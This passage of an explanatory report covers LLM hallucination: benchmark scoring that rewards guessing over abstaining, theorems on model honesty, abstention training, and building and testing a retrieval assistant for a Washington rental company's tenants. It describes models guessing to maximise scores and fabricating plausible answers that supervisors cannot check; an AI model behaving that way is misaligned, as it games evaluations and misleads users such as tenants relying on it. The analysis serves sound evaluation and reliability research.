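Kalai and colleagues apply these bounds only to pretrained models. They point out that anyone could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator to build a system that never hallucinates, if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim instead that every possible language model must hallucinate. In their proof, they list all models and all questions, then define the correct answers so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second model about the second question, and so on. But they choose these answers only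 to contradict the models, and they count any other output as a hallucination, even a refusal. The proof therefore has little bearing on whether a bank's chatbot could decline questions about fees it has no record of.

### When guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a poor guess has a better expected score than declining. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × L. This is better than the zero for declining only if p is above L/(1 + L).

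A model that is 60% sure should therefore guess on some tests and decline on others. With a penalty of 3, for example, guessing has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

| Confidence needed to answer | Points lost for an error | Expected score of a guess at 60% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 0.6 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Guess |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

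Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. In OpenAI's summary of the work, they illustrate the effect of this scoring with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model is slightly better on accuracy alone, but if each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

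They propose putting a confidence target in the question. For example, the prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, and states a penalty for errors that makes this the best policy. They want the developers of widely used tests to do this, because a few specialist hallucination tests cannot outweigh all the scoreboards that reward guessing. Stating the target also lets a single model suit different uses. A best guess may be fine in a trivia game, while in a pharmacy the model should decline to answer when unsure, and it can only adjust to the difference if the prompt mentions it.

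Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers a question twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary instructions, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. At a penalty of zero, however, the researchers used a different version that picked the better of the two answers, so that result is little evidence about declining.

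The models declined more often as the stated target rose, but not nearly often enough. Kalai and colleagues found that, without the safeguard, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so each would have done better by answering nothing. A confidence target works as intended only if the model's confidence is accurate, as *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) states explicitly. A model that overestimates its chances of being right will still answer too often, even when it follows the rule.

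The argument about incentives is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The argument shows what a model should do to maximise its score, and the experiment shows which safeguards a developer would adopt under each rule. Neither shows that changing the scoreboards would change how models behave. OpenAI's comparison is some evidence against the idea that scoreboards determine whether models guess, since the company released a model that declined to answer half of the questions in SimpleQA while accuracy was still commonly a headline figure.

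### What evaluators have changed

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, two months after the original paper. Its net score is equivalent to a 50% confidence target, because a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. At launch, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score has since risen to 67. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes the test among its measures of factuality, but it is still a specialist test of the kind that Kalai and colleagues expected to have limited influence.

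A change to a legal benchmark comes closer to their proposal. Artificial Analysis now checks each piece of work in its version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark against the source documents, and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This scoring favors leaving out a doubtful claim but not declining a whole task, because a fabricated memo and a missing one both score zero.

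Researchers who train models have made more use of stated confidence targets, but a deployer can also use them without any training. *I-CALM* (2026) tests this by stating in the prompt what an unchanged commercial model gains or loses by answering, declining or being wrong. The *Nature* results suggest that such a prompt will make a model more cautious, but that the accuracy of its answers is unlikely to match the number in the prompt.

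### A researcher who may not exist

Mason and Anand's first theorem concerns a model that sees only the question. Their example is "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" In world A, Yamamoto published the study, so an honest model gives its conclusion. In world B, Yamamoto does not exist, so an honest model declines to answer. They call a model epistemically honest if it does the right thing with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a margin of error below 0.5.

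If ε is 0.1, a model that is honest in both worlds must give the study's conclusion at least 90% of the time in world A and decline at least 90% of the time in world B. But it receives the same question in both worlds, so its responses have the same probabilities in both. The probabilities of giving the conclusion and of declining would then add up to at least 180%, which is impossible.

With retrieval, a model could search for the study and find it in one world but not the other. Mason and Anand accept that such a model could behave honestly, but their second theorem is that it could not learn to. They assume a supervisor who rewards the model's answers and can do only a limited amount of checking on each one. Suppose the model gives a plausible account of Yamamoto's findings, and verifying it would exceed that limit in either world. The supervisor sees the same question and answer in both,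 with no result from a check, and so gives the same reward. Training then adjusts the model in the same way in both worlds, so it doesn't teach the model to keep the answer in A and drop it in B. Mason and Anand add that supervisors usually prefer a plausible answer to a refusal, which favours fabrication.

Hiring more judges does not help if each one sees only what the previous judge passed on, because no information enters along the way.

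### What the weights already contain

Software has checked the formal results, but their assumptions may not describe real systems. The first theorem keeps the model fixed while the world changes, whereas in real training a different world can produce a different model. If Yamamoto had published a widely discussed study, the training text would have been different, and so would the weights. A model trained in a world with the study could give its conclusion, a model trained in a world without it could decline, and each would be honest in its own world. A single model doesn't need to be honest in both. If it did, no model could be honest about the capital of France, because we can imagine a world in which France has no capital.

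The theorem does apply where the training text would have been the same either way, as with events after the training cutoff, studies that never appeared online and a shop's current refund terms. Even then, the definition of honesty is strict, because it requires a correct answer whenever one exists. A model that replied "I don't know" about Yamamoto in both worlds would count as dishonest in world A, though most people would call that ignorance and a deployer could accept it.

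Some evidence suggests that a model's weights also contain information about what it knows. Anthropic found a circuit in one model that produces "I don't know" by default, and a signal that switches it off for familiar names, according to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026). The signal sometimes fired when the model recognized the name but lacked the relevant fact, and the model then invented an answer. A common surname like Yamamoto might well trigger it. This looks like a fault that better training could reduce, so it seems unlikely that models are strictly incapable of judging their own accuracy.

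The second theorem covers only answers that are impractical to check, and developers do not have to train on those. They can reward a model on questions whose answers they already have and hope that the habit of declining carries over to other questions. Kadavath and colleagues' predictor of whether a model would know an answer did carry over to new kinds of task, though unevenly. Mason and Anand limit the theorem to supervision after deployment, because people who prepare training data can spend as long as they like on each example. This is an odd restriction for a theorem about learning, because it excludes training before deployment, the main way of teaching models to abstain.

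### Whether showing sources is enough

Both theorems support the case against what Mason and Anand call text-only observation, where a supervisor or user sees only the model's words. Showing sources can get around this, depending on where the sources come from. If the model writes "see section 4 of the terms and conditions", the reference is more text that the model may have invented. If the software attaches the passage it retrieved, with a link to the stored document, the reader has something the model did not write. Mason and Anand explicitly say that their impossibility result does not cover systems that expose such records.

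Even a reference written by the model can help by making its answer easier to check. The second theorem assumes that the answer takes too much effort to verify. If the model names a journal and gives a document identifier for Yamamoto's study, a clerk can look it up in a minute, and the assumption no longer holds. But this establishes only that the study exists. Someone still has to read it and compare it with the answer, and the study itself may be wrong.

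Mason and Anand conclude that when users see only text, the system's owner alone can verify its honesty, because no one else has access to the internal records. A deployer that runs its own retrieval at least has a record of which passages the model received, even if the provider reveals nothing about the model's probabilities.

### Training models to abstain

The best argument that poor self-assessment isn't permanent is that models have improved. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, and that abstaining well may not require a very capable model. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little must judge whether it knows enough. Results on AA-Omniscience partly support them. The lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis listed in April 2026 was 17%, and in December the two Gemini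 4 models had rates of 4%, though the questions changed in between.

Researchers have also found ways to reward abstention directly. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) observes that models that search for information before answering never learn to decline from a right-or-wrong reward. Its method first estimates how often a version of the model that always answers gets each training question right. The model then earns more for declining questions that this version usually gets wrong. Declining earns about 0.8 points on a question this version gets right 20% of the time, and about 0.1 on one it gets right 90% of the time. A further adjustment keeps the model from declining every question.

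Getting a model to follow a stated confidence target has been harder. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained a model with the exact prompt that Kalai and colleagues had proposed, choosing a new target at random for each question. The model hallucinated less as training went on, but it declined to answer about equally often whatever the target was. Methods that train with one fixed penalty have a similar drawback, since every deployer gets the same level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method that teaches models to decide whether to answer based on the target in the prompt. If leading developers adopt something like it, a deployer could set the level of caution with a single sentence.

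Models that use retrieval still need this training. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful. *CalibraRL* (2026) examines a retrieval setting in which a model's confidence rose with its accuracy but was far too high. The calibration error was about 32 percentage points, and many wrong answers had a confidence above 80%.

All of these training methods need reference answers, because a developer cannot reward a model for declining at the right time without knowing which answers it would have gotten wrong. Developers have plenty of reference answers for trivia and mathematics, but not for a particular bank's fees or council's parking rules, so a deployer has to test whether the model's caution carries over to those questions. Even if it does, a well-judged "I don't know" does not give a customer the fee they asked about.

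## How a system answers from a curated knowledge base

To give a customer a usable answer, a deployer has to give the model the right document when the question comes in. Suppose a company that rents out homes only in Washington State runs an assistant for its tenants, and one asks, "How many days does my landlord have to return my deposit?"

Under Washington State law (*RCW 59.18.280*), a landlord must hand over or mail any deposit refund within 30 days after the rental agreement ends and the tenant moves out. The landlord must include a statement of the reasons for keeping the rest. A refund mailed by day 30 can lawfully arrive later.

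### Choosing the documents

Web pages give three different deadlines for returning a deposit in Washington. Justia's *2011 Washington Code* (2011) and the University of Puget Sound's template letter, *Request for Deposit Return*, both give 14 days. Solid Ground, which helps tenants, lists 21. The Tenants Union's *Sample Letter* demands the deposit within 21 days, then reprints an old version of the statute with a 14-day deadline. The group's FAQ gives the correct deadline of 30 days. The legislature has lengthened the deadline over the years, so most of these pages were presumably right when they were written.

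The company should therefore take the rule from the legislature. It also has to decide which document takes precedence when two conflict. The Washington State Legislature's index to the landlord-tenant chapter includes a section prohibiting waivers of the chapter's provisions, so a clause in the company's lease that allowed 45 days should not override the statute. A search engine can't work that out from the wording, so a person has to record it. On other subjects, such as office hours or where to drop off the keys, the company's own records are the best authority.

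### Recording owner, version and dates

Each document then needs a record that software can read. For the deposit rule it might look like this, with the company's details invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Washington State Legislature |
| Provision | RCW 59.18.280(1)(a) |
| Version | As amended by chapter 331 of the laws of 2023 |
| Applies to | Rented homes, but not mobile home spaces |
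| Valid from | Date the 2023 amendment took effect |
| Valid until | Open |
| Owner in the company | Compliance manager |
| Last checked | December 1, 2026 |

The validity dates matter most. The Northwest Justice Project's *Deposits and damages*, a guide for tenants, lists its author and the date of its last review, May 2, 2025. That is good practice, but the law may have changed since the review. The company should also keep superseded versions, with an end date on each, because a dispute about an old tenancy may depend on the old rule.

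*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) explains that one date per rule is not always enough. Legal databases need to distinguish valid time, when a rule has legal effect, from transaction time, when it entered the official record. In Washington, for example, the index already lists a section on alternative keys for buildings with electronic entry systems, but landlords don't have to offer these keys until January 1, 2027, according to the Northwest Justice Project's *2026 Changes in the laws affecting renters*. In December 2026, an assistant that treated every listed section as already applicable would tell tenants they have a right that has not yet taken effect.

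The record can also hold a hash, a short code computed from the file. Editing the file changes its hash, so keeping the original hash offers some protection against tampering. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists hashes and digital signatures among the ways to confirm that a document is authentic and unaltered.

### Splitting and indexing

Software next cuts the documents into passages, often called chunks, because a search over whole documents tends to miss details. Where it cuts matters a great deal in law. Subsection (2) of the deposit statute makes a landlord who misses the deadline liable for the full deposit. It mentions the 30 days, but subsection (1) specifies when they start, so a tenant cannot work out the deadline from subsection (2) alone. De Martim calls this kind of failure "mereological blindness", meaning the system has lost the relation between a part and the whole. A simple remedy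 is to keep short sections whole and attach the heading and opening clause to every piece of a long one.

In *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity*, Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) compared 36 ways of splitting documents from six fields. Groups of two paragraphs, each sharing one paragraph with the next, did best both overall and on legal text. With this method the top search result was relevant about 24% of the time, compared with 2–3% for fixed-length pieces. The comparison overstates the advantage of paragraphs, because the fixed-length pieces were only 100 characters long, barely a line of a statute. Splitting legal text by paragraph still makes sense, because drafters use paragraphs to mark the units of a rule.

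The software then builds two indexes. One lists the passages that contain each word. The other represents the meaning of each passage as a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

### Searching by words and by meaning

The usual keyword method, BM25, scores a passage by how often the question's words occur in it. It gives more weight to rare words and less to each repeat, and adjusts for passage length. It works poorly when tenants and drafters use different words. The tenant asked about the "return" of a deposit, but RCW 59.18.280 says "refund" and does not contain the word "return."

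Embedding search can bridge that gap. An embedding model produces the vectors, and texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The software turns the question into a vector too and compares it with each passage by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q · d multiplies the vectors number by number and adds the products, and |q| and |d| are the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. If each vector had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96.

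Many systems run both searches and merge the results. A common method is reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the raw scores and uses only each passage's position in the two lists:

RRF(d) = 1 / (60 + keyword rank) + 1 / (60 + embedding rank)

Suppose the company's index still contains the 2011 text of the deposit statute, along with the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 59.20.180*, which gives landlords of mobile home spaces 14 days. The search might then produce these invented scores, with some other passage third in the keyword list.

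| Passage | Deadline | Cosine similarity | Embedding rank | Keyword rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit statute, 2011 text | 14 days | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | 0.0328 |
| Mobile home statute | 14 days | 0.81 | 3 | 2 | 0.0320 |
| Deposit statute, current text | 30 days | 0.86 | 2 | 4 | 0.0318 |

The only correct passage comes last. Real scores would differ, but two versions of a rule have nearly the same wording and therefore nearly the same vectors, so neither search can reliably rank the current one higher. De Martim argues that better embeddings will not solve this, because similarity does not determine whether a rule was in force on a given day. The validity dates solve it if someone has recorded them, because the software can then exclude every passage that does not apply today before it searches. This removes the 2011 text.

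The mobile home statute passes that filter because it is current law. If the company rents out no mobile home spaces, the "applies to" field can exclude the statute. If the company does rent them out, the assistant may have to ask which kind of tenancy the person has.

### Reranking the shortlist

A reranker is a model that reads the question together with one passage and scores how well they match. This is slower than comparing stored vectors, so the reranker scores only a shortlist. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, retrieves four times as many documents as it needs and keeps the quarter that the reranker scores highest. For the deposit question, a good reranker would probably rank the ordinary deposit statute above the mobile home one, since the tenant didn't mention a mobile home.

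*From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026) measures what each kind of search adds, using 23,088 questions about 7,318 financial documents. The table shows the share of questions for which the right document was among the top five results.

| Method | Right document in top five |
|---|---|
| Embedding search with an invented answer | 54.4% |
| Embedding search | 58.7% |
| Keyword search | 64.4% |
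| Both, merged, with a second search if the results look poor | 65.8% |
| Both, merged | 69.5% |
| Both, merged, with a summary added to each document | 71.7% |
| Both, merged, then reranked | 81.6% |

Reranking helped most. Keyword search beat embeddings, probably because company names and reporting periods appear word for word in both questions and documents.

The worst method, HyDE, has a model write a hypothetical answer and then searches for passages that resemble it. Akarsu and colleagues suggest that invented figures pulled the search away from the right document. The same could easily happen with deposits, because if the hypothetical answer included 21 days from the model's memory, the search would favor passages about 21 days. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), a team's report from an evaluation of search systems, also found no clear benefit from this kind of query on 15 development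 topics.

Results for financial reports may not carry over to law. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) found that adding keyword search made it easier to pick the right document but lowered precision and recall for the text within it, and its main experiments used embeddings alone. Elsewhere the gain can be small but useful, as in an Anthropic result cited by *PILLAR* (2026), where adding keyword search cut the share of failed retrievals from 3.7% to 2.9%. A deployer can find out whether keyword search helps with its own documents by testing it on a few hundred real questions, each labeled with the passage that answers it.

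### Writing, citing and declining

The software now assembles a prompt from the question, today's date and the best passages, which it numbers. It adds an instruction such as "Answer only from the passages below, give the passage number for each claim, and if they do not contain the answer, reply that you cannot find it." The passages make the model far more likely to answer "30 days", but it may answer from its weights despite the instruction.

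A good reply would be, "Your landlord has 30 days after your rental agreement ends and you move out to send your refund, with a written explanation of any deductions (passage 1)." The software can then replace the passage number with a link to the stored text and its version, and reject any number it did not supply. This prevents invented citations, but establishing that the passage supports the sentence takes a separate check and a grounding score.

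Sometimes the system should not answer, for example when the search finds nothing in force, the reranker scores every passage low, or the answer depends on something the tenant has not mentioned. It can then ask for the missing detail, link to the relevant page without interpreting it, or pass the question to a member of staff. *Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Knowledge Graph Expansion* (2026) describes a system for telecom manuals that fell back in this way on 3.6% of questions.

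It is hard to decide when the passages are too poor to use. In one method Akarsu and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1-mini judged the top five documents and started a new search if none looked clearly relevant. It searched again for 63% of questions, which the researchers take as a sign that the first search often did badly. But the first search had put the right document in the top five for 69.5% of questions, so the model must have rejected the right document in about a third of all cases. The extra searches made the results slightly worse. An assistant that used such a judge to trigger its fallback would turn away many tenants whose answer it had already found.

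### The original formula

Retrieval-augmented generation takes its name from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system read each retrieved passage separately and added up the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and z is a passage. The sum runs over the top few passages. The search component computes p(z | x), the weight of each passage, which grows exponentially with the dot product of the passage and question vectors. The language model computes p(y | x, z), the probability of the answer given the question and that passage.

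Suppose the current deposit statute has a weight of 0.6 and the mobile home statute 0.4. The model gives "30 days" a probability of 0.9 given the deposit statute and 0.05 given the other. The total for "30 days" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56. If "14 days" has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.9, its total is 0.37, so the system ranks "30 days", the right answer, higher.

A second version of the formula computes the sum separately for each token, so different passages can supply different parts of an answer. For example, when the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, one passage had the most influence at the start of the title "The Sun Also Rises" and another at the start of "A Farewell to Arms".

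Lewis and colleagues trained the language model together with the part of the search component that encodes questions. The training data contained only questions and answers, with no labels showing which passage to retrieve. The knowledge base was Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words.

Most current systems still search for passages but no longer compute a weighted sum over them. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) dates an early example, Fusion-in-Decoder, to 2021. In that system, the model draws on all the passages at once as it writes. A typical deployer now combines a ready-made embedding model with a commercial language model, trains neither, and puts every retrieved passage into one prompt. The language model can therefore compare passages and notice that one concerns mobile homes, which it could not do when it read each alone.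 However, the deployer no longer has explicit numerical weights showing how much each passage contributed to the answer.

The purpose has shifted too. On one set of questions, the 2020 system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. Lewis and colleagues present this as an advantage over systems that can only copy answers from a passage. It would be a fault for the rental company, because a tenant who followed the citation would not find the answer there.

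### What other designs guarantee

Searching documents is only one way to use a knowledge base. The alternatives differ mainly in what a deployer can rely on.

| Design | What it guarantees | How the deposit answer could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | The model receives text from approved documents | The search misses the statute, or the model misreads it |
| Knowledge graph | Recorded links between rules, versions and dates decide which text applies | Someone recorded a link or date wrongly |
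| Database lookup | The same query always returns the same stored value | The software queries the wrong row, such as mobile homes |
| Fixed approved answers | A person approved the exact wording | The system matches the question to the wrong answer |
| Long context without retrieval | No search can lose the right passage | The model overlooks it among many others |
| Agent that searches repeatedly | Nothing beyond document retrieval, but more chances to find the text | It stops too early or follows a wrong lead |

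A knowledge graph stores facts as linked entries. *An Ontology-Driven Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (2025) builds one from the hierarchy of laws, their cross-references and their successive versions. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) has a model consult such a graph through a fixed set of queries that people can audit afterwards. De Martim recommends this division of labour, with the model interpreting the question and writing the reply while explicit rules select the version of the law in force. The argument is convincing for courts and legislatures, but de Martim offers no measurements, and a graph of an entire legal code is expensive to build.

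The rental company can get most of the benefit from a table. One row would hold the state, the type of tenancy, the dates, the deadline and a link to the statute, and the model would only need to fill in the query and phrase the result. A fixed answer would work just as well for a question that tenants ask this often. Both methods work only if someone foresaw the question, so document retrieval is better for the many questions that nobody prepared for.

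Long context means giving the model the whole knowledge base with every question. The landlord-tenant chapter would probably fit in a leading model's prompt. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) maintains that full documents give worse results than selected passages, even with today's larger prompt limits. Sending full documents also costs more per question, and the company would still have to remove outdated versions first.

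An agent decides what to search for next. This is unnecessary for the deposit deadline but useful for a question such as "Can they charge me for carpet cleaning if I never got a move-in checklist?" The carpet rule is in RCW 59.18.280 and the checklist rule is in RCW 59.18.260, so a single search could easily find only one of them. Datta and colleagues recommend splitting such questions into smaller ones and searching for each, and they note that the better answers take longer and cost more.

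### What curation adds, and what it costs

Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. The system answered 287 questions twice, once from articles the service had commissioned and edited, and once from its own web searches. Five experts reviewed a large share of the answers. They objected to at least one cited source in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed (35%), almost always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They objected to the curated articles far less often, and only for being out of date. Neither the fluency of a web answer nor its relevance to the question indicated whether its sources were sound.

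The model answered more of the questions with the web than with the curated collection. The collection had about 670 relevant articles, all written between 2011 and 2013, while the questions came from the debate before a 2026 referendum. When the articles did not cover a question, the model usually declined to answer. An up-to-date collection would have covered more, so the study probably overstates how much coverage a deployer loses by using a curated collection.

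Listing preferred websites in the prompt is a poor substitute for curation. Einarsson and colleagues found that such a list raised the share of citations to the listed sites only from 12% to 21%. A deployer who wants the model to use certain sites has to restrict the search itself. The researchers are wary of such restrictions in public services, because whoever chooses the sources also shapes what citizens learn. The rental company also has a conflict of interest, since it could leave out the subsection that makes a landlord who misses the deadline liable for the full deposit. Tenants could check for such omissions if the company published its list of documents.

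Curation mostly takes people's time. The Icelandic archive took 87 contributors, and it went out of date when the work stopped. The rental company's task is much smaller but ongoing. The Northwest Justice Project lists four bills affecting Washington renters in 2026, with provisions taking effect on several dates between June 2026 and January 2027. None is listed as changing the deposit deadline, but the compliance manager has to read them to find that out. When a rule does change, someone has to add the new text, put an end date on the old one, rebuild the index, correct any fixed answers and run the test questions again. Ideally they do this before the change takes effect. Otherwise, the assistant will give tenants the old rule with a working link to an official source.

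## How outputs are checked against their sources

A working link leads the tenant to the source cited for a sentence, but that source may not support the sentence. Most systems that check for support use a second piece of software, either before the user sees the answer or later, on a sample of stored answers. Deployers can use the same software to test a system before launch.

### From an answer to a grounding score

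An answer often mixes supported and unsupported statements, so the checker first splits it into claims, short statements that a reader could verify one at a time. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives an example in which a chatbot's three-sentence reply about returning headphones contains five claims: the customer can get a refund, the customer has to return the headphones within 14 days, the customer pays for shipping, the company will process a full refund, and the company will process it within 5–7 business days.

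A language model usually splits the answer into claims. Each claim has to make sense alone, so the model must replace pronouns with what they refer to, such as "they" with "the landlord". A mistake at this step can cause a correct answer to fail the check. *CanLegalRAGBench* includes a case where the software confused the government with an employer while rewriting a claim.

The checker then pairs each claim with a passage. If the answer has numbered citations, it can look only at the cited passage, which also catches a true sentence with the wrong citation. Alternatively, it can compare the claim with every passage the model received and accept it if any of them supports it. *CanLegalRAGBench* does the latter, and its grounding score is

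G = (1/m) × Σ max Supp(a, e)

where m is the number of claims, a is a claim and e is a passage. Supp(a, e) is 1 if the passage supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The maximum is over all the passages, so one supporting passage is enough.

A passage supports a claim here if it entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage has to accept the claim too. A statute that requires landlords to send refunds within 30 days does not entail that they usually do. A checker that compares a claim with one passage at a time will also reject a claim that needs two. For example, an answer to the tenant's question about carpet cleaning and a missing checklist needs two passages because the two rules are in different sections of the law.

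### A grounded answer that is wrong

Suppose the rental company forgot to put an end date on the 2011 text of the deposit statute, and the search returns that version. The assistant's reply contains five claims.

| Claim | Does the 2011 text support it? | Is it true in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord has 14 days to send the refund | Yes | No, the limit is 30 days |
| The landlord must explain any amount kept | Yes | Yes |
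| A refund mailed on the last day is on time | Yes | Yes |
| A landlord who misses the deadline owes the full deposit | Yes | Yes |
| The refund must go by certified mail | No | No |

The grounding score is 4/5, or 80%, although only three of the claims are true. If the software deletes the claim about certified mail, the score rises to 100%, but the reply still answers the tenant's only question incorrectly. The checker correctly compared the claims with the text it received, but that text was out of date, and only the missing end date could have shown this.

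The example also shows why an average is a poor basis for releasing short answers. A deployer who required a score of 80% would have released the claim about certified mail with the rest of the answer. It is safer to require support for every factual claim and decide in advance what happens when a claim lacks support.

The system can delete an unsupported claim or have the model rewrite it from the passages. It should then check the answer again, because deleting an exception can make the rest of the answer false. If the unsupported claim is the one that answers the question, repairing the answer leaves nothing useful, so the system should decline to answer or pass the question to a staff member.

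Professional users may prefer to see the doubtful parts. GPT-Legal, a tool that IMDA built with the Singapore Academy of Law, summarises court judgments. It highlights paragraphs with weak support in the judgment and names that appear only in the summary. This is reasonable for lawyers, who can look up the original, but a tenant would probably ignore the highlighting.

### Finding which part failed

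The grounding score doesn't show whether the search found the right passages or whether the answer left something out. IMDA recommends testing these separately, using questions for which the deployer has written the expected answers and, ideally, identified the passages the search should return.

Retrieval recall is the share of those passages that the search found, and retrieval precision is the share of the passages it found that are on the list. If the carpet question needs two passages and the search returns five, but only one of those two, recall is 50% and precision is 20%. IMDA suggests working on recall first, because models are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant passages. If recall is high and the answers are still inaccurate, too much irrelevant text may be the cause.

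For the answer itself, precision is the share of its claims that are accurate according to the expected answer. Completeness is the number of accurate claims divided by the number of claims in the expected answer. Suppose the expected answer about deposits has four claims: the 30-day limit, the explanation, the rule on mailing and the penalty. The reply in the table makes five claims and gets three of these four right, so its precision is 3/5, or 60%, and its completeness is 3/4, or 75%.

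Unlike the grounding score, this test can catch the 14-day error, but only if the expected answer has the current limit. To save time, people often have a model write the questions and answers from the knowledge base, and if the model used the 2011 text, the expected answer will also be 14 days. Someone should take the answers directly from the statute, at least for the questions where an error would matter most.

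Recall and the grounding score together help locate a fault. Low recall suggests a problem with the search, while high recall with a low grounding score suggests a problem with the model. If both are high and the answer is still wrong, the problem is probably in the knowledge base.

The last part of the test uses questions that the system should not answer. Software can check for the exact text of a refusal if the system uses a fixed message, but another model has to recognise refusals that the model words itself. The most informative questions are close to the system's real job. For a flight-booking assistant, IMDA suggests requests to book a hotel or cancel someone else's ticket.

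### A test of an airline's assistant

Singapore Airlines has a search assistant on its public website that answers travel questions from the airline's own databases. After testing it internally, the airline also brought in Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the test design in enough detail for another deployer to copy it.

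The test had 2,800 questions. About two-thirds were fully synthetic, and the rest were altered versions of questions from the airline's internal tests, with changes such as misspellings and synonyms. A language model split both the assistant's answers and the reference answers into claims. A judge model then checked each claim in the answer against the reference, which gave precision, and each claim in the reference against the answer, which gave recall (the measure that IMDA also calls completeness). Resaro combined the two into an F1 score:

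F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the deposit reply, F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or about 67%. F1 is low if either part is low, so an assistant can't get a good score by making one safe claim and leaving out everything else.

A second stage measured grounding, retrieval precision and retrieval recall to find the cause of any problem. Resaro ran both stages on the original and altered wording, because the system also has to work for travellers who misspell their questions.

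Resaro published the method but not the scores, so outsiders can't tell how well the assistant did. Its suggestions for future tests point to two weaknesses in the design. Every claim counted equally, so omitting a visa requirement would lower the score no more than omitting a minor detail. Each question also needs to be run several times, because the assistant can answer the same question differently. The results also call for caution because a large share of the questions were synthetic. Resaro recommends continuing to test after launch with real questions that differ as much as possible from the original set.

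### Taking the answer away

The hardest questions to decline are those on the right topic whose answers are missing from the knowledge base. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) describes KnowOrNot, an open-source tool from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, that produces such questions automatically. The tool splits the source documents into single facts and has a model write a question and answer for each. It filters out similar pairs so that ideally only one entry can answer each question. Then, for each entry, it removes that entry, asks its question with the rest of the knowledge base still available, and records whether the model declines.

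This test needs no reference answers, because the correct response is always to decline. The test depends on the filter removing every entry that contains the fact, since any leftover entry would make an answer legitimate.

Foo and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4o with 331 questions about Singapore's immigration services, pension system, health insurance and driving rules. The table shows how often the model declined to answer.

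| Instruction to the model | No entries supplied | All remaining entries | Five most similar entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cite a source, or indicate that none is relevant | 1.8% | 26.6% | 40.2% |
| Use only the supplied entries, and otherwise decline | Not tested | 49.2% | 60.7% |

The stricter instruction helped a lot. The model also declined to answer more often when given five entries than when given the whole collection, perhaps because a larger collection contains more material that looks close enough to answer from.

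Even in the best setup, the model answered 130 of the 331 questions without the fact it needed. A judge model rated only 33.1% of those answers as even partly correct, which leaves about 87 mostly incorrect answers, or 26% of all the questions. How often the model declined to answer also varied by subject, from 51% for pensions to 84% for driving rules, so a deployer can't assume a result from one knowledge base will hold for another.

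The model dates from 2024, and current ones are probably better at declining. The test also did not include a grounding check, which should stop many of the model's answers because no entry supports them. As with hallucination rates, a system that declined every question would get a perfect score, so deployers should ask the same questions again with the facts restored and count how many the system still declines.

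### Whether one model can check another

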